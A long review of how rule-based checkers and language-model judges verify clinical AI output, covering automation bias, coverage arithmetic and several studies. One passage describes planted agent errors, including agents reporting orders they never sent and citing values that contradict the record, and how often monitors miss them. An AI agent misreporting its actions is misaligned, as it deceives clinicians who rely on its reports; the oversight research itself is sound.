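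It is much easier to measure the time saved by suppressing findings than to count the real problems missed. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home*, filters cut the median number of alerts from 74 to 5 per patient per day. The study could not establish whether the remaining alerts still included signs of a patient getting worse.

Suppressing all undetermined findings would discard much of what the model contributes. The model is worth adding largely because it reads letters and notes as well as coded data, and a checker that reads only coded data can't settle a finding that depends on a letter.

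A system could show the finding with a note that nobody has checked it, but the best evidence on a similar notice suggests that readers may not treat the note as neutral. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination. The clinicians handled three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned them either to see every prediction or to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them.

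The results below cover the conditions for which the AI's prediction was likely to mislead. Nearly all of those predictions were wrong.

| | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatment withheld | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Misleading predictions replaced by the message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The message removed the extra overtreatment but not the extra undertreatment. Clinicians left more patients untreated than they did without AI, even though each had ticked a box acknowledging that the model might still have predicted the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral to mean the condition was absent. Undertreatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too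 small to test that difference.

The effect might be weaker in the hospital, because the experiment's message hid the prediction, whereas an undetermined finding can stay on the screen in full. But showing only "not checked" still seems risky. A better note would give the reason, for example that a letter mentions a penicillin allergy and the coded allergy field is empty. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of consumer research, offers some indirect support, citing work in which people caught more errors when they had a description of where the AI tends to fail.

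Sending every finding to a person is safest only if that person has time to check it. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system whose software produced 53,106 interruptive alerts a month, taking up about 71 hours of staff time. That is just under five seconds per alert, too little time to open a scanned letter. Doctors must also divide their attention among alerts. In the trial described in *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*, software invited doctors to enrol heart failure patients. The 216 clinicians who saw its 1,191 invitations enrolled 23 of 145 eligible admissions. On a day when a doctor saw an invitation, they typically also saw 28 unrelated alerts.

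Uncertain allergy warnings seem to work especially poorly as pop-ups. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites a study in which clinicians overrode 86.3% of drug allergy alerts, often because the alert concerned a mild reaction or a probable match rather than a definite allergy. But an override is not necessarily a mistake. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that the clinician may already know about the exception or be dismissing a duplicate.

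Instead of triggering a pop-up, a finding can go on a list that a pharmacist works through in time set aside for it. But *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found randomised evidence only for alerts that interrupt. It also describes an alert so hard to override that it delayed patients' treatment. A hospital might reasonably interrupt the doctor about a possible penicillin allergy just before the first dose and leave less urgent findings for the pharmacist's list.

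The reason for the abstention can also determine who gets the finding. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a paper on language models that face incomplete evidence, separates asking for more information about the patient from handing the case to a clinician. For the allergy finding, a nurse can ask the woman what happened when she last took penicillin and enter the answer in the coded field. The checker can then settle this finding and any later one like it. The warfarin finding needs a doctor's judgement.

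A second model costs little to run and could put the most likely problems at the top of the pharmacist's list. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* supports using a model judge to help prioritise cases for human review, but warns that one model's errors may coincide with another's. If both models misread the same ambiguous letter, the second adds no protection, and the table's figure of 20 missed problems would be too low. The finding should remain undetermined whatever the second model's output, because no deterministic check has confirmed or rejected it.

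### What a "confirmed" label does to its reader

Clinicians may check findings less carefully once a system marks them as confirmed. No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested labels assigned by a deterministic checker. The closest studies examine unlabelled advice, ratings assigned by other models, and citations.

Unlabelled advice is already persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment in which 44 physicians in Pakistan were given six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Their diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage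 points.

A label can reduce such errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice again contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group also saw a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each piece of advice, and scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the closest test so far of labeling individual pieces of advice. But the same group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, so the trial can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of that information. The ratings were also averages of three language models' assessments, and a deterministic checker's label might work differently.

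Average accuracy can also improve while misleading labels or evidence make some decisions worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered a total of 736 dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians had been right at first and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they judged that at least one did.

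That is a very large difference, but it comes from 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random. Wrong answers with convincing citations may have occurred on harder questions. The result is still worrying for systems that check evidence spans, because a clinician who sees a genuine quotation beside a "confirmed" label may not read the surrounding text in the record.

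A checker that is almost always right could make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The error rate was artificial, and a real checker should be wrong much less often. But a finding based on a mixed-up blood sample will carry the same "confirmed" label as hundreds of correct ones.

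In a working clinic, the opposite problem may be more common. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without advice from GPT-4o, which also marked each piece of advice green, yellow or, for critical concerns, red. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice marked red and rated 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 in full, 573 in part and 232 not at all, and the experts considered their decisions unjustified in 716 cases. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with advice and 2.0% in the group without, a difference that was not significant after adjustment.

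These clinicians saw real patients, with a median consultation of 11 minutes, while the physicians in the other experiments worked from written cases. If clinicians in practice mostly ignore good warnings, a "confirmed" label could help by showing which warnings rest on a repeatable check. This is the best argument for the label, but it still needs to be tested in a trial.

The wording of a result may matter as much as the check itself. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reports that university students relied on a "verified" label on AI-written study materials instead of checking for themselves, and that they placed their trust in the tutor who had done the checking. It warns that people can go on relying on such a label after the checking has become cursory, and recommends recording what was checked, who checked it and when. A deterministic checker can produce that record automatically. "Metformin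 prescribed; latest eGFR 24; label limit 30" takes up little more space than "confirmed" and shows the doctor that the program did not check, for instance, whether the patient takes her tablets.

Labels can also affect how people see unlabelled items. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, suggests that people may take an unlabelled image as true because they expect the platform to label every false one. A clinician could make a similar mistake by assuming that a list of confirmed findings means the program checked the whole record. For the invented patient, the list would include the metformin problem but not the warfarin and ibuprofen problem, which the proposer never reported.

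## How much of what matters can a checker cover?

A real problem can go unconfirmed for three separate reasons: the proposer doesn't report it, no rule exists for it, or the record lacks the data that the rule needs. If the check itself is correct, the share of real problems that end up confirmed is

p × r × d

where p is the share of real problems that the proposer reports, r is the share of the reported problems for which a rule exists, and d is the share of the problems with a rule for which the record also holds the data.

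Suppose p is 0.9, r is 0.7 and d is 0.8. The product is 0.504, so the system confirms about half of the real problems, even though each rate is at least 0.7. Out of 1,000 real problems, the proposer reports 900. Rules exist for 630 of those, and the data needed to apply them are present for 504. Of the other 496 problems, the proposer misses 100 and the checker returns 396 as undetermined, 270 because no rule exists and 126 because data are missing.

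Each share has to be calculated only among the problems counted in the previous one. Imagine 100 reported problems, of which 50 have a rule and 50 have the necessary data. The checker can settle 50 problems if these are the same 50, and none if the two groups don't overlap. Multiplying the two overall shares would give 25 in both cases.

If the invented patient's penicillin allergy is genuine and warfarin does her more harm than good, she has four real problems: metformin (A), amoxicillin (C), warfarin despite the risk of falls (D), and warfarin with ibuprofen (E). The proposer reports A, C and D, so p is 3/4. Rules exist for A and C, so r is 2/3, and the necessary data are available only for A, so d is 1/2. The product is 1/4. Finding B, the potassium of 6.8, doesn't enter the calculation because it was never a real problem, so the formula doesn't measure the trouble that rejecting it saved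 a doctor.

The formula also implies that a better language model might achieve little on its own. In the example with 1,000 problems, a perfect proposer would raise the confirmed share from 0.504 to 0.56, assuming that the extra problems had rules and data as often as the others.

### Planting known errors in a simulated health record

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured how many errors a rule-based checker catches when the researcher knows exactly what went wrong. The study uses MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks that physicians wrote for language models that act through software tools, known as AI agents. The agents look up results and submit orders on a test server with de-identified records of 100 patients. Ghafouri added 15 tasks on replacing potassium and magnesium because only three of the original tasks required a medication order.

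Two open-weight models attempted every task twice, for a total of 1,260 runs. From these, Ghafouri selected 137 that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Scripts produced another 56 correct runs, including 32 of the 34 with a medication order. Ghafouri then made copies of the correct runs and put a single error into each copy, which produced 416 faulty runs. The checker and six model judges assessed them, and the judges could see the agent's actions and reasoning and the server's responses.

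| Error | What changed in the run | Number | Caught by the checker | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | A lookup or order used another patient's number | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong dose | The dose was ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Unit swap | The number stayed the same but its unit changed | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Ignored result | The agent ordered, or failed to order, against the laboratory value | 60 | 100% | 85% |
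| Skipped check | The agent ordered without the required laboratory lookup | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | The agent cited a value that contradicted the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| False completion | The agent reported an order that it never sent | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code | The code was valid but meant a different test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | | 416 | 71% | 87% |

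This checker examines every run without waiting for a proposer, and the simulated record contains the data it needs, so the 71% mostly reflects which rules exist. The rules cover the patient's identity, required laboratory checks, doses, reported values, and whether the agent sent the orders it claims to have sent. None of them compares an order's code with the one the task required, so all 60 wrong codes passed.

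The figure also depends on the mix of errors. Ghafouri planted 60 wrong codes but only 18 wrong doses. Giving the eight types equal weight would raise the checker's score to 75%, and leaving out wrong codes would raise it to 83%. If a hospital's agent made mainly wrong-code mistakes, the checker would catch almost none of them.

The checker seems to have had more trouble catching errors that the agents made by themselves. It flagged a quarter of the 1,260 original runs for breaking at least one of its rules. The benchmark's grader accepted 587 runs, and the checker flagged nine of those, so it must have flagged roughly 45% of the 673 runs that the grader rejected. Some of the rejected runs may only have given a wrong answer to a question, with no unsafe action for a rule to catch. Even so, the 45% figure is a reason not to expect a rate of 71% in practice.

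Together, the checker and the majority of judges caught 97% of the planted errors. The table shows that for every type except misreported values, either the checker or the judges caught all the errors, so any error that got past both was a misreported value. The judges were surprisingly bad at catching these. In a review of 40 cases that judges had called safe, nine of the explanations included a statement that the value contradicted the record.

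Adding more judges helped less than adding the checker. Ghafouri scores a judge by the share of faulty runs it flags minus the share of matching correct runs it flags. The best single judge scored 0.81, and all six together scored only about 0.85 because their mistakes largely overlapped. The judges also depended on access to data. When they saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones.

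### How many of the warnings would be right?

The study cannot measure the checker's false-alarm rate. Ghafouri selected the correct runs because they had passed the checker, so the rate on those runs is necessarily zero.

When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings false. According to Ghafouri, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right if 1% of runs were faulty. In 10,000 runs, the judge would catch 85 of the 100 faulty ones. It would also flag about 257 of the 9,900 correct ones at a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, which the paper would round to its published 3%. So 85 of its 342 warnings would be right. If 5% of runs were faulty, the share would rise to 63%.

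The same arithmetic applies to the checker. At the 1% error rate, if it caught 71% of the faulty runs and wrongly flagged just 1% of the correct ones, about 42% of its warnings would be right. The only evidence of its real false-alarm rate is that it flagged nine of the 587 accepted runs (1.5%), using rules written with these tasks in mind. In each of the nine, the agent correctly placed no order but hadn't looked up the laboratory result that would justify this, which a strict reviewer could also call an error.

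Rules can do much worse than that. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, rules alone blocked two AI agents 67 times, and 23 of those blocks were justified. Adding a model judge, Gemma-4-31B, raised the total to 240 blocks, of which 76 were justified, so about two in three blocks were unjustified with or without the judge. High-severity errors fell from 19.8% to 16.1% with the judge, and the agents completed 62.0% of their tasks either way.

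In finance, *FinVerBench* (2026) tested a program that checks 15 accounting relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. The program raised no false alarms, but here too that was guaranteed, because the researchers had built the clean statements to satisfy all 15 relationships. It caught only 52.8% of the planted errors, including every error that broke a link between two financial statements but just 14.2% of the errors in comparisons between years.

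### When the rule is switched off or the data are in a letter

A rule counts towards r only if the hospital is running it. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that publishes hospital safety ratings, tests this for prescribing software. In the test, described in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, hospitals enter orders for simulated patients and see which of the dangerous orders trigger an alert.

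One vendor's rules scored 94% on this test with everything switched on, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*. Hospitals averaged only 53.9% in 2009 and 65.6% in 2018, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *EHRs have slightly increased safety performance over the last decade*. These averages cover every vendor's software, so the gap to 94% has more than one possible cause. But some hospitals have probably switched rules off, and the alert burden described earlier would give them a reason. Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool Guidance* (2025) also sets a modest pass mark, requiring alerts for at least 60% of the frequent serious errors in the test.

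The study of the vendor's product also cites earlier research in which each 5% increase in a hospital's score was associated with a 43% lower rate of preventable harm from drugs. The association is so large that other differences between hospitals probably explain part of it, but it still suggests that the test measures something relevant to patients.

Missing data can make a good rule useless. In *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026), a rule-based system found none of the true risks in "special populations", a category that includes frail older people and patients with poor kidney function. According to the paper, the system missed them because the relevant facts were in notes and laboratory reports instead of coded fields. A method that used a language model to read the text found most of the risks. The rule-based system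 would probably do better on kidney function in a hospital that stores laboratory values in coded form, as the invented patient's does, but frailty is harder to get from a database.

Even coded data may not mean what they appear to. Before their main study, Normand and colleagues looked at medication reviews in the English records. Patients' medicines changed within three months after 30.8% of reviews with codes such as "recommendation to stop drug treatment" and after 30.2% of reviews with codes for continuing it. A checker that treated a stop code as proof that a doctor had stopped a drug would often have been wrong.

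### Which failures on real patients could a rule have caught?

Normand and colleagues' study comes closest to showing how these limits affect real patients. The records covered 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, and the researchers chose 300 patients from a test set of 200,000. A hundred of them had triggered at least one of ten coded safety rules. Another hundred had triggered none but were similar to the first hundred in age, sex, number of prescriptions and contact with their doctor. The last hundred had also triggered none, and the model had flagged half of them. The researchers excluded 23 patients for poor data, leaving 277.

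Only 46.9% of reviews were fully correct, because the model made errors in the steps after flagging. It flagged all 206 patients who had a real problem, but it identified every issue correctly in only 121 of them, and in 71 of those 121 it also proposed the right remedy. The other 59 fully correct reviews were among the 71 patients who had no problem.

Because p is a share of problems and a patient can have several, the 206 flagged patients do not establish that p is 1. When the researchers ran the model repeatedly and had a model judge score the results, the model found 57.3% of the issues on the reference list. With that value for p and the earlier values for r and d, the confirmed share would be 0.32. The 57.3% is uncertain because the reference list came from a clinician who had seen one of the model's reviews, and because the model judge had to decide which issues matched.

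The researchers counted 178 failures in 148 patients. They did not test whether fixed rules would have prevented these failures, so the last column below is an estimate based on their descriptions.

| Failure | Number | Example | Could a fixed rule catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information was missing | 51 | Stopping verapamil without finding out why the patient took it | In a minority of cases |
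| Standard guidance that didn't suit the patient | 49 | Restarting several heart drugs in a frail patient | Rarely |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two tablet strengths as an accidental duplicate | Sometimes, with a careful rule |
| Factual error | 25 | Claiming that a heart drug was an opioid | Usually |
| Right aim, unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of gradually | In a minority of cases |

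A checker is well suited to catching the factual errors. In three cases the model misdescribed Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate. It implied that the tablets contained clopidogrel, that they were a calcium channel blocker, and that they were an opioid. A program could have rejected each claim by looking up the brand in a drug dictionary. Eleven other factual errors involved a threshold that contradicted British guidelines. A checker with the right threshold could have caught those too.

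Thirteen of the other failures also look checkable. In nine, the model missed a specific safety concern, such as a patient taking methotrexate (a drug for arthritis and some other conditions) without a prescription for folic acid. In the other four, it advised immediately stopping a drug that patients need to come off gradually, and a program could check such advice against a list of those drugs. Together with the 25 factual errors, these make up 38 of the 178 failures, or about a fifth. Careful rules for duplicate prescriptions would catch some more.

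Most of the rest depended on what the doctor knew or still needed to find out. One patient was taking methotrexate with naproxen, a painkiller that interacts with it. The model identified the interaction and advised withholding the methotrexate. A deterministic checker could have confirmed that the patient was taking both drugs and that they interact. But the advice was poor, because stopping methotrexate might have brought back a serious illness, and the clinician thought the right step was to call the specialist who had prescribed it.

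The study may understate how well a model can use context, because the records contained no free-text notes. The prompt also told the model to recommend decisive action, which could explain some of the overconfidence. However, the repeated runs suggest how much seeing the model's output swayed the clinician. When asked again whether a patient needed an intervention, the model gave the same answer as in its first run an estimated 87.8% of the time, while the clinician agreed with that first answer 95.7% of the time.

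### The case for a model judge

A model judge needs neither a rule nor coded data, so in principle it can assess the findings that a checker leaves undetermined. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia et al., 2025) provides some of the best evidence that this can work. Twelve physicians graded the risk of 840 medical texts written by language models, including radiology summaries, Spanish translations and answers to questions about medicines. The scale ran from 1 to 4, and levels 3 and 4 counted as unsafe. Without special training, GPT-4o flagged 83.5% of the unsafe texts and passed 86.1% of the safe ones.

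The paper also introduces MedVAL, a way to train judges without any labels from physicians. One language model writes a normal version of a text and a version with deliberate errors. The severity of the errors, δ, can be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. A second model, which acts as validator, then estimates the severity in each version. If its estimates are a for the normal version and b for the damaged one, the pair gets the score

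M = 1 − [a² + (b − δ)² + (b − a − δ)²] / 6

The score, M, is 1 if the validator's estimates are exactly right. Only pairs that score at least 0.9 go into the training data for the new judge. This filter is fairly loose. If δ is 0.67 and the validator answers 0 and 0.33, its estimate for the damaged text is one level off, but M is 0.96. If δ is 1 and the validator gives the same two answers, M falls to 0.85 and the pair is excluded.

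Across five models, the training raised the average F1 score for telling safe from unsafe texts from 66% to 83%. F1 combines the share of unsafe texts that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are right. Much of the gain comes from the smallest model, which went from 15% to 81%. Without it, the average rises from 79% to 83%. GPT-4o's score dropped from 85.8% to 84.9% because the trained version flagged fewer unsafe texts, though it also passed more safe ones.

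Aali and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with individual physicians on 90 texts that several physicians had graded. GPT-4o was no worse than a single physician, within a margin of five F1 points. The sample is small, but the comparison matters because the realistic alternative to a model judge is often one busy doctor or no review at all. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might do better.

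Still, more than half of the texts in this test were unsafe, mostly because the researchers had asked for errors. If only 1% were unsafe, about 8% of the trained GPT-4o's warnings would be right; if 5% were unsafe, about 31% would be. A judge with these error rates could sensibly rank cases for a pharmacist, but its warnings would be a poor reason to interrupt doctors.

Judges may also keep a familiar warning when it no longer applies. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) gave 28 language models questions about drug safety, then changed a patient detail so that a different answer was correct. Average accuracy fell from 63.6% on ordinary guideline questions to 45.1% on the changed ones, and every model did worse. The models had the most trouble when the new detail should have narrowed or removed a warning. Their explanations often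 mentioned the detail, but their answers kept the warning. A fixed rule with a written exception would apply the exception every time, provided the detail is in a coded field.

### Problems that nobody reports

A second model could also check for omissions by reading the whole record and looking for anything the proposer missed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar approach on notes that AI systems write from doctor-patient conversations. In that study, an omission is a fact that the transcript establishes but the note leaves out, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin.

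The researchers corrected a set of notes against the transcripts, then made flawed copies, removing one fact from 293 and adding or altering one in 202. They measured how often a judge rated the flawed copy below the corrected note, counting a tie as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Eight versions of a judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on additions and alterations, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

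Even those scores overstate how well the judges would do in practice, where nobody has a correct version of the note to compare with. When the judges assessed one note at a time, the best of the versions that gave numerical scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The likely reason is that the judge can look up an added claim in the transcript, while a missing fact leaves no text to check. Asking the judge to look for missing information, taking eight votes and having a program rewrite the instructions all failed to produce a usable detector. Detection improved when the model had to list the facts in the transcript first and then check whether each one was in the note. Fox and colleagues split this procedure into separate model calls, which flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the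 complete ones. A single long prompt that followed the same procedure, with more room for reasoning, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively.

So the better method still missed more than six in ten. Both methods also failed when the note repeated the missing fact under another heading. Real notes often repeat facts this way, which made the test hard to build. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of attempts failed a later check, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

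There are reasons for some caution about the low scores. The eight judges could not reason before answering, a restriction meant to reflect the cost limits of everyday use. A judge from a second model family, which could not run without some reasoning, caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. The lead author works at Composo, and the team uses one of the tested judges in production, although that judge also did badly on omissions. Physicians also did poorly in an experiment that Fox and colleagues cite. They caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions in AI-written messages, but they caught other errors at about the same rate.

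The result is compatible with the good scores in the MedVAL study, because a judge could score well there while being weak at detecting omissions. Of the errors that physicians found in that study, 45.7% were invented claims and only 14.0% were omissions.

### Running the rules over the whole record

A hospital can catch some omissions by running its rules without waiting for the proposer, as older decision support does. The program searches every patient's coded data for cases that meet each rule's conditions and creates a finding for each match. It can then mark which findings the proposer also reported. The rules give the program a list of things to look for before anyone has read the record, much like the list of facts that helped the judges.

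With this arrangement, p drops out of the formula for confirmed problems. The share becomes r × d, measured over all real problems instead of only the reported ones. Suppose rules and data are available for the 100 omissions in the earlier example as often as for the reported problems. The rules would then find 56 of the omissions, raising confirmed problems from 504 to 560. The 396 undetermined findings would still come from the proposer, and both would miss the other 44 omissions.

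For the invented patient, the program would find the warfarin and ibuprofen problem but not the penicillin one, because an empty allergy field doesn't trigger the rule. The hospital therefore still needs the proposer's undetermined findings, even if it runs every rule it has.

Normand and colleagues ran rules over records in this way to select patients for their study. They took ten indicators from a published list of 56 prescribing safety indicators and turned the English descriptions into database queries. This took more work than the descriptions suggest, because a rule about anti-inflammatory painkillers, for example, needs the codes for dozens of products, and a rule about monitoring needs a definition of how recent a blood test must be. They used Claude Code, an AI programming assistant from Anthropic, to write the queries and look up the codes. They excluded two of the ten queries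 after finding errors in them during validation.

The clinician reviewed 73 patients flagged by the remaining eight rules and agreed in 51 cases that the problem needed action. Agreement varied widely by rule, from 5 out of 10 for methotrexate without a recent liver test to 15 out of 15 for two clear contraindications, which were anti-inflammatory painkillers in patients with a peptic ulcer and the heart drugs diltiazem or verapamil in patients with heart failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a hospital could run some rules on everyone with little wasted effort and should be more selective with others. Reviewing the other 22 patients still had some use, since 20 of them had something else wrong.

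The language model named the same problem in 43 of the 52 cases where the clinician had agreed with the rule. (The paper gives the number of such cases as 51 in one place and 52 in another.) Running the rules independently would have caught the nine it missed. But the clinician confirmed problems in 46 of 95 patients who had triggered no rule. After adjusting for how they had chosen these patients, the researchers estimated that 41.5% of people who triggered no rule had a problem that needed action.

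That estimate is probably too high, because the clinician could see what the model flagged. The researchers also chose the rules to find complex patients, not to cover every kind of prescribing problem. Even so, the eight working rules flagged only about 0.14% of patients at any one time. A hospital could add the rest of the published list and many rules of its own, but each would help only with problems that somebody can express as a condition on coded data.

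## Who decides which findings a program can settle?

Every rule in a checker needs a condition that a program can evaluate, and somebody has to decide which conditions qualify. Written rules rarely make this clear. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare two timestamps to check whether the firm disclosed a conflict in time, but a person has to judge whether the conflict was material, meaning important enough to matter to a client.

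A condition is *checkable* if a fixed procedure can settle it exactly from the stated facts, without interpretation. Otherwise, it is a *judgement condition*. The distinction doesn't depend on how difficult the condition is to settle. Counting business days across several countries' public holidays is tedious, but a fixed procedure can do it. Recognising a material conflict of interest takes judgement, even in an obvious case such as a broker who owns half of the company he recommends.

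Medical rules also mix precise conditions with vague ones. STOPP/START is a list of 114 criteria for prescribing to older people. In *Evaluation of clarity of the STOPP/START criteria for clinical applicability in prescribing*, Sallevelt, Huibers and colleagues (2020) examined how clear it is when each criterion applies. Two of the researchers, a trainee in geriatric medicine and a trainee hospital pharmacist, rated each condition from 1 to 7. The condition "if eGFR <30" scored 100%, meaning both gave it the top mark. "With severe hypertension or severe heart failure" scored 33% because it doesn't define "severe". Only 38 of the 114 conditions scored above about two thirds.

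A hospital could make "severe hypertension" checkable by defining it as, say, a systolic pressure of 180 or more. The hospital would then be making one judgement for all patients instead of leaving it to each doctor. Lawyers similarly distinguish a rule, whose content is set before anyone acts, from a standard, whose content is set when somebody judges what a person did.

### What a wrong decision costs

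Rhodes calls it *over-claiming* when a system treats a judgement condition as checkable. The firm's program might pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and its records would then show compliance that nobody had assessed. *Under-claiming* is the opposite error, such as paying for a model judge to compare two dates. Somebody will notice under-claiming on the bill, but over-claiming is harder to notice because the resulting verdict looks like any other.

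If a programmer wrote a rule such as "over 75 and taking warfarin" to settle the invented patient's warfarin finding, the checker would confirm the finding for her and every other patient over 75 on the drug. The "confirmed" label would hide that nobody had weighed the risk of falls against the risk of clots.

Small error rates also build up, since a rule gives the right result only if the system handles all its conditions correctly. If a system sorts 95% of conditions correctly and its errors are independent, it will sort all ten conditions of a rule correctly only about 60% of the time.

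### Can a language model sort the conditions?

Some recent systems give this decision to a language model. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a program that turns policy documents into rules and uses a model with a fixed rubric to decide whether each rule has an objective pass-fail test. In *SCOPE* (2026), a model splits each rule into parts, writes code for some of them and leaves the subjective ones to a second model.

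Rhodes tested whether models can reliably decide which conditions a program can check. The study is a single-author preprint from a company, Confidential Core AI. It uses 832 conditions from six collections: the EU's AI Act (175), guidance from FINRA, which regulates American brokers (56), the rules of one working credit agent (73), synthetic policies (328), and two sets of clear cases (200). The clear cases are 120 instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count, and 80 conditions about the quality of open-ended answers. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B each labelled every condition as checkable or not. Including repeat tests with different instructions and wordings, the models produced about 22,000 labels.

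Rhodes measures agreement between two models with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of conditions to which both models gave the same label, and p_e is the share expected if each had assigned its labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For every pair of models, it was between 0.92 and 0.99 on the clear cases and between 0.20 and 0.50 on the 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA.

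GPT-4o labelled 41 of the 231 conditions checkable, and Llama labelled 145 checkable, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. They agreed on those 39 and on 84 that neither labelled checkable, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 123/231, or 0.532. Random labelling in the same proportions would give an agreement of 0.418, so kappa is 0.20.

Since nearly all of GPT-4o's set lies inside Llama's, the two models seem to rank the conditions in much the same way but use different thresholds for calling one checkable. A firm can't simply use the strictest model, though, because which model is stricter changed on the credit agent's rules. There, GPT-4o called 62 of the 73 conditions checkable and Llama called 48 checkable, 47 of which were also on GPT-4o's list. Rhodes suggests that these rules look mechanical because they name database fields.

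The counts in the next table follow from Rhodes's published percentages. According to the reference labels, 78 of the 231 regulatory conditions and 24 of the 73 agent conditions needed judgement.

| | Regulatory conditions called checkable | Of these, needed judgement | Agent conditions called checkable that needed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 152 | 17 | 15 |
| Claude Opus | 75 | 5 | 7 |
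| GPT-4o | 41 | 1 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 145 | 29 | 11 |
| All four agree | 33 | 1 | 7 |

Suppose a system handles N conditions and sends a share q of them to code, and a share f of those sent to code need judgement. The system then makes N(1 − q) calls to a model judge and sends Nqf conditions to code that needed judgement. For 100,000 conditions with the same mix as the regulatory text, using Sonnet's labels would mean about 34,000 calls to the judge and 7,400 conditions wrongly sent to code. Using GPT-4o's labels would mean about 82,000 calls and 430 conditions wrongly sent to code.

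When all four models called a regulatory condition checkable, they were right 97.0% of the time, but they found only 32 of the 153 checkable conditions (20.9%). On the agent's rules, all four called 41 conditions checkable and were right about 34 (82.9%). Opus wrongly called seven of the agent's conditions checkable, and the other three models made the same seven errors, so requiring agreement removed none of them.

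However, the 82.9% depends on how mixed conditions are classified. The agent's rule set marks 20 of its 24 judgement conditions as mixed, meaning they need both a program and a judge. Rhodes counts them as judgement conditions, which is the cautious choice because a program alone would skip part of each one. If they counted as checkable, only four judgement conditions would be left. Opus called just one of those four checkable, so the 41 unanimous conditions could include at most one error. The fall from 97% to 83% therefore comes almost entirely from mixed conditions. The error rates for single models are also very uncertain, because there are only 24 judgement conditions.

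The reference labels for the regulatory text have a different weakness: a language model assigned them. As a partial remedy, one person sorted 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing any model's answers. Agreement between the models was again low, with kappa between 0.34 and 0.48. But this time all four models tended to under-claim, so the finding that models err in opposite directions did not hold for whole rules.

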